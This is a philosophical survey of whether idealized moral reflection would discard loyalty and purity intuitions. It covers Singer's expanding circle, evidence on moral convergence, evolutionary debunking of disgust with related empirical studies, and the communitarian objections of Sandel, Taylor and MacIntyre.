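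Singer develops this reply by separating what an individual should do from what moral code a society should have. He agrees with Godwin about the individual, provided that the books would do so much good and the valet's life matters only to himself and his son. But he argues that a code requiring everyone to act this way would fail, because children, the sick and the old get better care from their families than from an impersonal bureaucracy or the general benevolence of strangers. A sensible code therefore encourages family feeling. Singer compares moral reformers who ignore this to the town planners who replaced untidy old districts with towers, lawns and motorways, and found that they had made the city sterile.

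Special ties are therefore justified because they serve everyone. This is a substantial defence of loyalty, but only as a means to something else. It also has an odd consequence, which Singer accepts, following Sidgwick: an action may be right if done secretly even though the public code should condemn it. A doctor may be right to tell a patient a merciful lie, and her colleagues may also be right to censure her for it. By the same reasoning, a clear-sighted son could be right to leave his father in the fire even if his neighbours were right to condemn him.

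Bernard Williams, an English philosopher and critic of utilitarianism, made the classic objection to justifying special ties by appeal to a general moral principle. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he considers a man who can rescue only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. If the man is moved by the thought that she is his wife and that in situations like this it is permissible to save one's wife, Williams says he has had "one thought too many", because the fact that she is his wife should have been enough.

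A utilitarian can answer that the man doesn't need to think about the justification during the rescue, as long as it is available afterwards. That works well for emergencies but less well for idealized reflection, in which a person is supposed to have all the relevant thoughts. If Singer is right, a son who spends a year thinking about his duty to his father will conclude that it rests on the benefits of a general practice, and that another practice with greater benefits would deserve the same support. He might go on loving his father as before, but if he takes the conclusion seriously, his loyalty now depends on the practice continuing to produce those benefits. Williams's example gives us reason to count that as a loss, and the son has not found that he was wrong about his father.

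### What liberals and conservatives already share

Another argument for discarding the binding intuitions uses the findings of moral foundations theory. Defenders of the theory have suggested that liberals should learn to appreciate loyalty, authority and sanctity, because conservatives already recognize liberals' moral concerns as well as their own. In a 2015 article, *Can't We All Disagree More Constructively?*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer argued that conservatives should give something up instead. If both sides already accept care and fairness, he reasoned, they can settle their disagreements on that basis, whereas only conservatives rely on loyalty, authority and sanctity.

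This is a reasonable proposal about legislation. A state that punished the woman with the flag would owe her a reason, and it is better if she can recognize it as one. But Sauer's argument doesn't show that the binding values are mistaken, or that a conservative who reflected would stop holding them, because people can agree on two values without having any reason to think those are the only ones.

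The argument also proves too much. Suppose a third party who cares about suffering but not fairness joins the discussion. Care is now the only value everyone shares, so by the same reasoning liberals and conservatives should both give up fairness. Few liberals would accept another person's indifference to fairness as a reason to abandon it.

The survey results also don't divide the values neatly into shared and disputed ones. Graham and colleagues found that liberals give the binding foundations some weight too, and the two kinds of fairness that Atari and colleagues separated appeal to opposite sides. Liberals and conservatives may agree that fairness matters but disagree about whether a hard worker should be paid more than a lazy one. If only shared values should be kept, the case for keeping some kinds of fairness is nearly as weak as the case for keeping loyalty.

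### Liberalization as evidence of moral truth

If Singer is right, moral concern should have widened over history, and other writers have looked for evidence of this. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the most extensive attempt in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), a history of the decline of violence. Pinker counts Singer's escalator of reason as one of several causes of the decline, along with stronger states and growing trade. He also argues that much past violence was moralistic. People burned heretics and fought duels because they believed that purity or honour required it. On his account, societies became less cruel partly because people came to argue more about harm and fairness and less about the demands of tribe, authority and the sacred.

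Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics*, uses some of the same history to argue that liberal values are objectively true. By liberalism he means recognizing people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual, and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. He cites estimates that 10 to 30 percent of all deaths in small-scale societies without states were caused by other people, and that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Slavery was once widely accepted and is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are today.

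Huemer then tries to eliminate the other explanations. Genes change too slowly to explain the shift, and no gene for racism vanished from the American population when segregation laws ended in the 1960s. Culture can change quickly, but that doesn't explain why so many societies moved the same way on slavery, war, torture and the vote. He sees the same convergence in science. Astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela now agree about how the Earth formed, although their ancestors told very different stories, because they all have some access to the facts. Huemer thinks people likewise have some access to moral facts through intuition, and have slowly overcome the biases that obscured them. His examples of apparent bias include the beliefs that members of one's own group matter more than outsiders and that one's own children matter more than other people.

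Even if Huemer is right about liberalism, it doesn't follow that the binding intuitions are errors. A person can believe that all people are moral equals, respect their dignity and oppose needless violence, and still think it shameful to insult his father. The history is evidence against loyalty, authority and sanctity only where people used them to justify conquest, slavery or persecution. Huemer goes beyond that evidence when he calls parental partiality a bias, and he assumes that the correct view is impartial. An evolutionary explanation of why parents favour their children doesn't show that they are wrong to do so unless we already think they should be neutral.

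Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts that there has been a broadly liberal trend, though he thinks Huemer overstates it, partly because a Western observer selects the examples. He thinks we can explain the trend without objective moral truths. The changes that Huemer lists influenced one another, so their happening together is no great coincidence. Societies also came to share technologies and economic systems, taught new norms to their children, drew lessons from past events, and needed rules to let strangers cooperate across the world. Reasoning about consistency helped too, since people who had accepted one reform could find it harder to resist a similar one.

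Hopster also sets out Singer's argument: we should respect the interests of people in our tribe, and there is no morally relevant difference between them and outsiders, so we should respect the interests of outsiders too. Huemer says that the second premise isn't a truth of logic and must therefore come from moral intuition, while Hopster thinks that people could arrive at it without any contact with moral facts. A loyal person rejects this premise, at least if "respect" means giving equal weight, and she can do so without being inconsistent.

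The post *Testing Moral Progress*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, offers the simpler explanation that growing wealth changes values in predictable ways. It adds that values have changed over time rather than converged, because opinion may vary as much now as it did thousands of years ago. Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023) denies the convergence for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that societies have always agreed on basic values, so moral truth had no original disagreement to overcome.

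These disputes matter because the historical trend is good evidence about idealized reflection only if reflection caused much of it. If Hopster is right, reasoning contributed, but so did trade, schooling and the practical problems of living with strangers. When people became more liberal because they grew rich, the change in their views does not show what they would have concluded from better arguments.

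### Safety and the size of the circle

Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, sets out the view of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell in order to criticize it. Buchanan and Powell reject what they call evolutionary conservatism, the claim that human psychology evolved for life in rival groups and therefore can't sustain much wider concern. Many people now grant moral standing to animals and to severely disabled people who could never help them in return, which a psychology built only for useful alliances would not allow. Buchanan and Powell think hostility to outsiders is a flexible trait that appears when life is harsh, or when enough people believe it is. They call inclusive attitudes a "luxury good" because this hostility need not appear when people are safe and prosperous.

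Huemer considers a similar idea and rejects it. He points out that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure but not at all liberal. He also argues that people have lived in prosperous societies too briefly to have evolved a special response to prosperity. The first objection is serious for any theory based on personal comfort. The second is weaker, because even poor societies had good and bad years, and enemies who came and went. A tendency to close ranks under threat could therefore have evolved without modern prosperity.

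Changes in attitudes to treason fit the security explanation. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on science and statistics, observes in *The Narrowing Circle* that the United States has executed nobody for treason in decades, although people have spied for its rivals. Gwern suspects that the country is too safe for a traitor to do it much damage, and that the leniency would disappear if it faced a real threat. If so, the leniency may not be a sign that Americans have outgrown a harsh view of loyalty.

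If this is right, the outcome of ideal reflection depends on whether we imagine the person thinking in safety or in danger. The ideal thinker is usually assumed to be calm because fear distorts judgment, which seems fair when the fear is groundless. But someone who has never needed her neighbours to defend her may not understand what loyalty is for, even if she knows all the facts about war. A procedure that removes the distortions of fear but not those of comfort would favour concern beyond the group from the start.

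Sauer raises a practical problem for Buchanan and Powell. Poor and violent societies most need people to include outsiders, but on their theory people there are least able to do so. He proposes relying on institutions, which can secure cooperation whether or not individuals feel well disposed towards strangers. He also suggests redirecting disgust, since he thinks revulsion explains more exclusion than a lack of empathy does. If institutions can secure cooperation this way, fairer treatment of outsiders is not good evidence that people's loyalties have weakened, because a clerk can process a foreigner's claim correctly and still believe that his own people matter most.

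### Gods, graves and sacred places

Gwern mainly argues that the history of the expanding moral circle leaves out whatever has fallen outside it. Ancient Greeks consulted oracles on matters of state, filled the temples at Delphi with gifts, and believed that gods punished whole families for damaging a shrine. Measured by the attention and sacrifice people once gave them, gods and sacred places were a huge part of the moral circle, and modern societies have excluded nearly all of them. Gwern adds that graves, estates and fetuses have also lost protection. The treatment of animals has been mixed. Medieval courts tried rats and insects and sometimes acquitted them, while modern societies have both animal cruelty laws and factory farms.

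The obvious reply is that nobody wronged Apollo by ceasing to believe in him. Gwern anticipates it by quoting C. S. Lewis, who said that people no longer execute witches because they no longer believe in them. Lewis thought this might be a great advance in knowledge but was no moral advance, just as a man isn't humane for putting away his mousetraps when he believes there are no mice. The comparison supports part of the case for reflection, since full information would remove any reverence that depended on false beliefs about gods. It also means that the decline of such reverence doesn't show that people have rejected sanctity as a value, because they may only have stopped believing in the things they held sacred.

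But correcting factual mistakes can't explain all of the narrowing. Gwern points out that atheists are a small minority in most countries, and that many believers still let profitable building projects take precedence over sacred sites. A woman can also object to a car park over her grandparents' graves without thinking that the dead will notice. Darius's Greeks and Indians did not have to believe that a corpse could feel anything to refuse his money. They disagreed about how to respect a dead father, but neither group would treat him disrespectfully for any sum. Singer uses the story to show how custom loses its authority, but it is at least as good an example of two peoples with different customs sharing a value.

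Some defenders of moral progress accept that the moral circle has narrowed and count this as an improvement. Sauer counts proper contractions of the circle as one kind of moral progress, and cases in which people rightly stop treating something as a moral matter, as they did with life insurance, as another. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, also hold that there is more than one basic kind. In the journal paper *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, Ruiz (2026) applies the point to binding values. Ruiz takes up Gwern's examples and argues that giving less weight to ancestors, sacred objects, tribes or nations may sometimes be progress. Ruiz also counts it as progress when a society comes to care less about honour, purity, sanctity and tradition, and more about harm, freedom and self-expression.

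This avoids the mistake of treating every moral improvement as an expansion. But it gives up one of the main attractions of Singer's theory, that a single process of reasoning explained why the changes counted as progress. If widening the circle to include animals and narrowing it to exclude ancestors are both progress, we need another standard to tell good changes from bad ones. Ruiz's standard appears to be whether a being has welfare or interests. Someone who thinks we owe respect to the dead, or to a holy place, rejects that standard, so she has no reason to accept the narrowing as an improvement.

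Ruiz also distinguishes the width of a moral circle, which is how many beings count at all, from its depth, which is how much weight each of them gets. Singer's circle is a cylinder, in which similar interests have equal weight whoever has them. Most people's is closer to a cone, in which everyone counts but strangers count for less than family. Many historical reforms increased depth by giving more weight to people who already had some standing, as women nearly always did. Such reforms can be large without making everyone's weight equal. Abolition required slaveholders to give other people's interests far more weight than before, but it did not require anyone to give a stranger's interests as much weight as his father's.

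## The case that purity intuitions are discredited by their origins

Singer distrusts loyalty partly because evolution so easily explains why people favour their own. Other philosophers apply similar reasoning to sanctity, or purity, but point to a more specific cause. They argue that purity judgments come from disgust, which evolved as a defence against infection. This is a debunking argument, an argument that a belief is unjustified because its cause has no connection with its truth.

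### From infection to impurity

*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates the idea with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, and one baobab species is in fact native to Australia, but you no longer have any reason to hold it.

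The philosopher Daniel Kelly made the best-known case of this kind against disgust in his book *Yuck!* (2011). He restates it in a later essay, *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology*. On his account, disgust combines two mechanisms, one that evolved to protect the gut from poisons and another that evolved to protect the whole body from parasites and disease. Both produce many false alarms, because avoiding a harmless object costs much less than touching an infected one. Disgust later became attached to social rules and group boundaries as well, but it kept its old properties. Applied to purity, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

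1. Disgust evolved to protect people from poisons and infection.
2. Disgust produces people's judgments that certain acts are impure and therefore wrong.
3. A response with this history does not track moral truth.
4. So purity judgments are unjustified, and a reflective person who learned this would give them up.

Suppose a woman hears about the family that ate its dog after a car killed it. She feels sick and judges that they did something wrong. She then learns that eating animals found dead was dangerous for most of human history, which would explain her reaction, and that the family cooked the meat properly and nobody fell ill. If the feeling was her only reason for the judgment, she is in the same position as the person who took the pill.

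Kelly argues that the properties that make disgust good at preventing disease make it bad at moral judgment. His objection is to disgust in particular, not to every evolved response. A fear of contamination sensibly keeps people away from a sick man's cup, but it may also stop them from wearing a murderer's freshly washed jumper. Disgust also varies widely between cultures, and Kelly thinks it can make people less sensitive to others' intentions and more ready to dehumanize them. He concludes that disgust never justifies a moral judgment, though a judgment that comes with disgust may be justified on other grounds. He compares disgust to an optical illusion, which we should disregard however compelling it is. Likewise, the woman might feel sick at the thought of the meal for the rest of her life without treating the feeling as evidence.

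In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum reached a similar conclusion from a different theory of disgust. She thinks disgust expresses a wish not to be reminded that we are animals who decay and die. In her account, powerful groups satisfy this wish by treating other people, such as Jews, women and gay men, as slimy or foul. This is a strong reason to keep disgust at people out of the law, but a weaker objection to disgust at acts. Someone can be revolted by a meal of dog meat without despising anyone, although the revulsion may easily spread to the people who ate it.

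Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene make a more general version of the argument, which *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (Kumar and May 2019) summarizes. Most people think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Greene attributes the second judgment to fast emotional rules of thumb that evolved for life in small groups and are unreliable for new problems. He and Singer think that only utilitarianism is left once people discard the intuitions that come from such rules. On their view, disgust is one of many automatic reactions that a reflective person should distrust.

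### Disease and moral values across countries

The first premise has wide support. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, describe two main theories. In one, disgust began as a rejection of bitter and poisonous tastes; in the other, it evolved specifically to help people avoid disease. Either would support Kelly's argument. To link disease to moral values directly, researchers have also asked whether people in places with more infection care more about purity.

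People in places with more infectious disease tend to score higher on purity, but also on authority and loyalty. Van Leeuwen, Park and colleagues (2012), in *Regional variation in pathogen prevalence predicts endorsement of group-focused moral concerns*, found that countries with more infectious disease in the past scored higher on the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity), after controlling for national income. Present-day disease did not predict these scores, and neither past nor present disease predicted scores on care or fairness. Atari, Reimer and colleagues (2022), in *Pathogens are linked to human moral systems across time and space*, compared 2,834 American counties and found that purity scores were higher where more people died of infections, after controlling for how each county voted. But the association was just as strong for authority (0.16 in standardized units,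 against 0.15 for purity) and nearly as strong for loyalty (0.13). Across 34 countries, they also found that past disease predicted authority and purity about equally well.

This complicates the case for debunking purity in particular. Few people think that respect for authority is a form of disgust, so a history of disease probably also affects moral values in some way other than through disgust.

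In *Parasite Stress and Pathogen Avoidance Relate to Distinct Dimensions of Political Ideology*, Tybur, Inbar and colleagues (2016) tested whether disgust links disease to traditionalism. They asked 11,501 people in 30 countries how disgusting they found things such as stepping in dog mess or sitting next to someone with red sores. They also measured traditionalism, for example by asking whether people agreed that old-fashioned values still show the best way to live. Countries with a history of more disease were much more traditional (a correlation of 0.70). If disgust explained this, people in those countries should also have been more easily disgusted, but Tybur and colleagues found no reliable difference. Within countries, more easily disgusted people were only slightly more traditional (a correlation of 0.10), so disgust accounted for about 1 percent of the variation between individuals.

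Even the strong national correlation may be misleading. Neighbouring countries share climates, ancestors and religions as well as diseases, so 30 countries are not 30 independent pieces of evidence. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed such data for up to 50 countries, allowing for these connections, and found that disease explained traditionalism no better than climate, biodiversity or population size did. Results within the United States are also mixed. *Moral concerns across the United States* (Van Leeuwen, Koenig and colleagues, 2014) concluded that none of the theories it tested, including the disease theory, explained the variation in moral values well. *Political Attitudes and Disease Threat* (Brown, Walasek and colleagues, 2023) found that, among 45,000 Facebook users, regional disease was associated with conservatism only in those over 40.

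*Pathogen disgust is associated with interpersonal bias among healthcare professionals* reports a stronger individual result. Among the medical workers and other people sampled, those more disgusted by signs of infection endorsed the binding foundations more, with a correlation of 0.24 after adjustment for their other moral concerns. The direction of causation is unclear, though. Landy and Goodwin point out that we often encounter disgusting things because somebody has broken a rule, by not washing or not clearing up after a dog. Strict people may notice such offences more and so feel disgust more often.

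The link with disease could also count in favour of some purity rules. Tybur and colleagues suggest that traditional rules about food and hygiene may have lasted longer in places with more disease because they reduced infection. A taboo on eating animals found dead would then have saved lives, even among people who believed in it for other reasons. The taboo's value would depend on what it now does for people's health, so this defence would be good in a village without clean water but poor in a modern kitchen.

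### Whether disgust produces the judgment

The second premise, that disgust produces purity judgments, is the easiest to test in a laboratory. Landy and Goodwin distinguish three ways disgust and moral judgment might be related. Judging an act wrong might make people feel disgusted, disgust might make an existing judgment harsher, or disgust alone might make them condemn an act they would otherwise think neutral. The debunking argument works only if the third is true, or at least a strong form of the second.

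In the usual experiment, people judge stories about wrongdoing while something unrelated disgusts them, such as a foul smell or a bitter drink. Landy and Goodwin combined 50 such studies, published and unpublished. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 of a standard deviation, which means about 54 percent of the disgusted participants would be harsher than the average person in the comparison group, instead of 50 percent. Landy and Goodwin also found signs that researchers had published successful experiments more often than failures, and correcting for this reduced the effect to about zero (−0.01).

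An experiment contradicts the premise in a different way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, had 36 Chinese students judge the same six acts on three occasions, while smelling strawberry, fish or plain water. If disgust has a special connection with purity, the smell of fish should have had the most effect on judgments of acts like drinking urine. It made no difference to those judgments, but the students judged acts like stepping on a kitten's tail more harshly when smelling fish than when smelling strawberry. The study had few participants and only three acts of each kind, so this result needs repeating.

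May (2018), in *The Limits of Appealing to Disgust*, concludes that disgust usually results from moral judgment rather than causing it, and at most slightly strengthens a belief the person already has. He notes that opponents of abortion who show repulsive pictures rally their supporters but convince few others.

However, these experiments undermine only part of the argument. A bad smell in the room is unrelated to the story, whereas the woman who hears about the dog is disgusted by the meal itself. Even if a stray smell had no influence on her, her revulsion at the meal could entirely explain her verdict. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Yuck! The Nature and Moral Significance of Disgust* raises a related concern, that Kelly doesn't settle how far disgust is about its object rather than merely caused by it.

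Kumar and May describe a general dilemma for debunkers. Influences that clearly distort moral beliefs usually have only minor effects, while those that are a main basis of the beliefs aren't clearly distorting. A smell of fish is plainly irrelevant to right and wrong, but it hardly changes people's moral judgments. Disgust at the meal may strongly affect their judgment, but it responds to what the family did, so a critic still has to show that it responds to morally irrelevant features of the act.

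### Julie and Mark

In Haidt's most famous example, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, decide to have sex one night while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, agree to keep it secret and never do it again, and feel closer afterwards. When interviewers asked students about the case, most said it was wrong. If they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the siblings had used contraception and suffered no emotional harm. Many eventually said that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. He thinks the students judged from a flash of revulsion and looked for reasons afterwards.

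This seems to be good evidence for the second premise, and it suggests that a purity judgment would not survive a demand for reasons. But the interviewer's reminders are convincing only if people believe the story. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), by the psychologist Edward Royzman and his colleagues, reports three studies in which people tended not to believe that the siblings' actions were harmless. An interviewer could still manoeuvre them into looking dumbfounded, though they later took back what they had said. Once the researchers accounted for people's beliefs about harm and about whether a harmless act could be wrong, the proportion who were truly dumbfounded fell to about zero.

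Participants could reasonably doubt the story, because a real brother and sister could not know beforehand that sex would do no damage. Condemning the pair for taking that risk is like condemning a drunk driver who got home safely. Other participants may have thought that incest is wrong whether or not it hurts anyone. They were not dumbfounded either, since they had a principle, but an interviewer who counts only harm as a reason would record them as having nothing to say. At least one experiment also suggests that a strong argument can soften people's verdicts on such cases.

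### Purity as perceived harm

The psychologist Kurt Gray goes further, arguing that moral judgment always follows one template, in which someone intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. The more closely an act fits this template, the more strongly people condemn it. On this view, purity judgments are judgments about harm, made by people who see victims where others see none. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, which Gray co-wrote, also questions the idea that only conservatives care about purity.

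Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, tested the theory on attitudes to health, where some psychologists also expect disgust to matter. Among 700 Americans, those who thought that unhealthy people harm others were much more likely to see health as a moral matter, while how easily they felt disgust made no significant difference. In experiments, describing an unhealthy habit as harmful to others made participants moralize it more, but disgust had no effect of its own. Health differs from sanctity, though, and the harm that a habit like smoking does to others is easy to see.

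Pratt and colleagues cite an earlier result that is closer to the case of the eaten dog. Asked who might be harmed when someone defiles a dead animal, 40 percent of participants named the animal, 35 percent named the person doing it and 5 percent named society.

If Gray is right, the debunking argument fails at its second premise, because purity judgments come from beliefs about victims. Full information could still discredit some of these judgments by showing that there was no victim. Someone who condemned the family because she thought dog meat would make the children ill should change her mind once she learns that it was safe. If she thought that children who eat their pet grow up callous, she should want to see the evidence. Which purity intuitions survive would depend on facts about harm, and there would be no reason to expect reflection to discard all of them.

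That works for illness and callousness, but not for the 40 percent who thought the dead animal was harmed, since they presumably know that a dead animal feels nothing. If they mean that it suffered an indignity, more facts about dogs won't refute them, and calling the indignity a "harm" only renames the disagreement about purity. Gray treats harm as something people perceive differently, which makes his theory easier to fit to the evidence but means that facts alone can't settle every dispute.

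There is also evidence against reducing purity to harm. In three studies reported in *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, participants judged defiling someone else to be as wrong as harming them, but defiling oneself to be worse than harming oneself. That difference would be hard to explain if defilement were only a kind of harm. Haidt and colleagues' flag and dog stories also count against the reduction, since some people condemned acts in which they saw no victim. Gray could reply that people who say "nobody was hurt" may still have a sense of harm that they do not report. But perceptions of harm may come after the condemnation and help to justify it, as some of his critics argue.

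### The origins of care and fairness

The third premise is that a response which evolved to prevent infection does not track moral truth. The same objection may apply to every moral response. Haidt traces care to protecting offspring and fairness to trading favours, and neither sounds like a method for discovering moral truth.

The philosopher Sharon Street generalized the problem in 2006. Evolution has shaped all our basic values, so anyone who believes in moral truths independent of human attitudes faces what she calls a Darwinian dilemma. According to The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?*, if our evolved tendencies are unrelated to those truths, our moral beliefs could be correct only by an extraordinary coincidence. If they are related, the believer has to explain why evolution would favour people who saw the truth over people who merely had more surviving children.

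The philosopher Guy Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking cannot be used selectively. If it works at all, it leads to what he calls a "truly radical upheaval" in our values. This should worry liberals who welcome the argument against purity. Greene and Singer already use their version against the intuition that we may not push a man to his death to save five others, which many liberals regard as a matter of individual rights. Even the impartial benevolence that Singer exempts is not clearly safe from debunking, because benevolence requires some idea of what is good for people, and evolution explains very well why pain seems bad.

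Kelly can avoid much of this because he objects to particular features of disgust, not to evolved responses in general. His argument then depends on whether those features distinguish disgust from other moral responses. False alarms and cultural variation do not. Pity is also easily misdirected, as when people give more to one child with a photograph than to thousands without, and cultures disagree about fairness. Kelly's point about contamination is much stronger. Nobody thinks that a man becomes guilty by being kind to a murderer's dog, but people do feel that a murderer's jumper is tainted, and few of them would defend that feeling on reflection.

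Whether disgust tracks moral truth also depends on what is morally true. Kumar and May stress that a debunking argument always needs a moral premise, which must be more plausible than the belief it targets. When someone debunks a racially biased verdict, the premise is that race is irrelevant to guilt, which nearly everyone accepts. To debunk purity intuitions, the premise must be that what disgusts people about an act is irrelevant to whether it is wrong. Someone who believes that certain acts are degrading even when they hurt nobody will deny this, and may say that disgust detects degradation roughly as pain detects injury. To persuade her, a critic would need cases where she agrees that disgust misled people, such as her grandparents' revulsion at mixed marriages. Those cases should make her more careful about relying on disgust, but she need not ignore it everywhere.

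Street's own solution is to give up independent moral truths and hold that what is valuable depends on people's attitudes. Dale and Saad compare this view with etiquette. Nobody tries to debunk table manners by showing that they might have developed differently, because we already think that custom makes them correct. Some accounts of ideal reflection similarly define right and wrong by what people would approve of. On these accounts, disgust's failure to track some further truth does not count against purity. The origin of purity intuitions in disgust matters only if the reflecting person objects to it, which she may not.

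### Defences of disgust

In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning, the physician and ethicist Leon Kass argued that revulsion can express wisdom we cannot fully put into words. He asked whether anyone has an argument that fully accounts for the horror of father-daughter incest, even with consent, or of eating human flesh. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But this leaves him no way to tell wise revulsion from the kind his readers' grandparents felt at mixed marriages. Kelly would add that if only one side of a dispute feels disgust, that fact alone gives no reason to believe either side.

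Other defenders claim less for disgust. The philosopher Alexandra Plakias thinks that critics mistakenly treat it as evidence that an act is wrong. She regards it as a response to wrongdoing, and sometimes a fitting one, because people copy each other and so rule-breaking spreads. This answers Kelly's point about contamination. If a few people at a firm begin to fiddle their expenses and get away with it, others will probably follow, so it makes sense to recoil from them, somewhat as we would from a man with a cough, though it makes less sense to recoil from their clothes.

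Victor Kumar, May's co-author, argues in *Foul Behavior* (2017) that critics have not shown disgust to be worse than the other emotions involved in morality. People often feel disgust at cheating, dishonesty and exploitation, and he thinks it fits these wrongs because they pollute relationships. Journal Entries' *Foul Behavior with Victor Kumar* (2021) describes this as eroding shared expectations of trust. This is a plausible defence of disgust, but someone could accept all of it and still see nothing wrong with the family's dinner. It does little for sanctity because a swindler's victims can complain of unfairness whether or not anyone feels disgusted.

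Jason Clark and Daniel Fessler raise the objection most relevant to idealized reflection. In a 2015 article, they argue that critics of disgust rely on liberal standards while appearing to assess the emotion neutrally. The objection applies to Kelly's claim that worries about spiritual pollution are irrational, which a Hindu or an Orthodox Jew who keeps rules of ritual purity has no reason to accept. It applies much less to his claim that disgust makes it easier to dehumanize people, because most religious traditions also condemn dehumanization.

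The debunking argument may not discredit every objection to eating the family dog. Suppose the woman who condemned the family imagines that they had cooked a stray killed on the same road. If that seems just as bad, she is probably objecting to dog meat, and the history of disgust may well explain her objection. But she may find that eating the stray only disgusts her, while eating the family's own dog still seems wrong. A defence against infection cannot account for the difference, because a pet is no more infectious than a stray. She might say that the dog had lived with the family for years and trusted them, and that they owed it a burial.

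## The objection that ideal reflection assumes a liberal self

The woman who thinks the family owed their dog a burial has a reason, but it would mean little to somebody who had never belonged to a household. Communitarian philosophers, who became known in the 1980s as critics of John Rawls, think that idealized reflection turns everyone into something like that outsider. Put together from several writers, their argument goes like this:

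1. Reflection needs a standpoint. Someone with no values at all would have nothing to weigh arguments with.
2. Idealized reflection supplies a standpoint from which a person regards all her attachments as optional.
3. Some attachments, for instance to a family, a nation or a faith, are part of who she is, and she can't regard them as optional and still have them.
4. She therefore loses these attachments before she hears any argument against them.

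If this objection is right, loyalty might well fade under ideal reflection, but that would not be evidence against loyalty as a moral value, because the method removed it at the start.

### Sandel's unencumbered self

The political philosopher Michael Sandel made the argument against a thought experiment in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. In the "original position", people choose principles for their society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, strong or weak, or even what they will value. Rawls thought they would choose equal basic liberties, and then allow economic inequality only where it benefits the worst off.

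Sandel's best-known statement of the objection is his 1984 essay *The Procedural Republic and the Unencumbered Self*, reprinted in Farrelly's *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004). He argues that Rawls's choosers are "unencumbered selves", who have aims, but none so important that giving it up would make them doubt who they were. They can join a community for what it offers, as people join a club, but they can't belong to one that has a claim on them before they choose it.

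Sandel thinks that nobody can see herself this way without weakening her loyalties, because part of a loyalty's force is that living by it is inseparable from understanding oneself as a member of this family or a citizen of this republic. Because of such ties, he argues, people owe some others more than justice requires "or even permits". In his view, a person incapable of them would lack character rather than be ideally rational.

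In *Democracy's Discontent* (1996), Sandel gives the example of Robert E. Lee, who opposed the secession of the southern states but resigned from the United States army in 1861 because he would not fight against Virginia. Sandel thinks we can't understand this as a moral dilemma unless Virginia had a real moral claim on Lee. The example is uncomfortable because Lee went on to lead an army in defence of slavery. A loyalty can be part of a man's identity and still be one he ought not to act on, so we need some standard besides membership to say when he ought to. In *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self* (1999), Dagger makes the related criticism that Sandel implicitly relies on liberal principles that he attacks.

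Sandel also argues that Rawls needs the loyalty he leaves out. Rawls holds that people have their talents by luck and don't deserve them, and that a society should treat those talents as a common asset. Sandel replies that if a talent belongs to me only by luck, it also belongs to my society only by luck, so the role of luck doesn't settle who should share the proceeds. People who must share with one another need some earlier tie that makes them a group. If so, at least one demanding idea of fairness depends on a binding intuition. Singer could avoid this conclusion by requiring people to share with the whole world, but Rawls's principle applies within a single society.

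In a later lecture, *The Constitution of the Procedural Republic*, Sandel (1997) contrasts the liberal idea of freedom as choosing one's own ends with an older republican idea of freedom as sharing in self-government. Loyalty matters to the republican idea because citizens can't govern themselves well unless they feel they belong to the community whose fate they are deciding. Someone who starts from this idea may therefore see reflection that loosens every tie as a loss of freedom.

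### Taylor and MacIntyre on where reasoning starts

The philosopher Charles Taylor gives the fullest defence of the claim that reflection needs a standpoint. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), he argues that people judge some desires to be noble and others base, as well as feeling some more strongly than others. They can make these judgments only within a framework, a background sense of what makes a life worth living. Someone who stepped outside every framework would have an identity crisis, unable to say what mattered to her, rather than see more clearly.

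Taylor thinks people can reason their way out of the framework they grew up in by showing that a new view clears up a confusion or takes account of something they had ignored. A son who leaves his father's church because he can no longer recite the creed honestly is relying on a value, honesty, that the church probably taught him. So Taylor's argument rules out judging all frameworks at once from outside, but it allows a great deal of change.

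The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre starts from the roles that people are born into. In a passage from *After Virtue* (1981), quoted in a lecture on VoiceTube, he writes that he is someone's son, a citizen of some city and a member of some nation, and that the debts and obligations he inherits from these roles form "my moral starting point". In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argues that standards of good reasoning also belong to traditions, and that liberalism is one more tradition, although liberals present it as neutral. On this view, full information, consistency and calm are conditions for reflection that seem natural within one tradition. A follower of Augustine might say that pride distorts judgment far more than agitation does, and put humility first.

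Traditions can still be criticized on this view. MacIntyre thinks that a tradition can fail by its own standards, when its adherents face problems they can't solve within it and a rival tradition can explain why. A believer could then rationally give up her sense of the sacred because her tradition had no answer to its own questions, rather than because she had failed to justify that sense to someone who never shared it.

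MacIntyre applied these ideas to loyalty in a 1984 lecture, *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* Liberal morality, as he describes it, asks people to judge as any rational person would, whatever their parentage or country, so it allows patriotism only within limits set by impartial rules. The patriot replies that he learned morality from a particular community, that the goods which justify its rules are goods of that community's life, and that he would probably not remain a moral agent without the community's support. If he is right, loyalty to the community is a condition of his having a morality.

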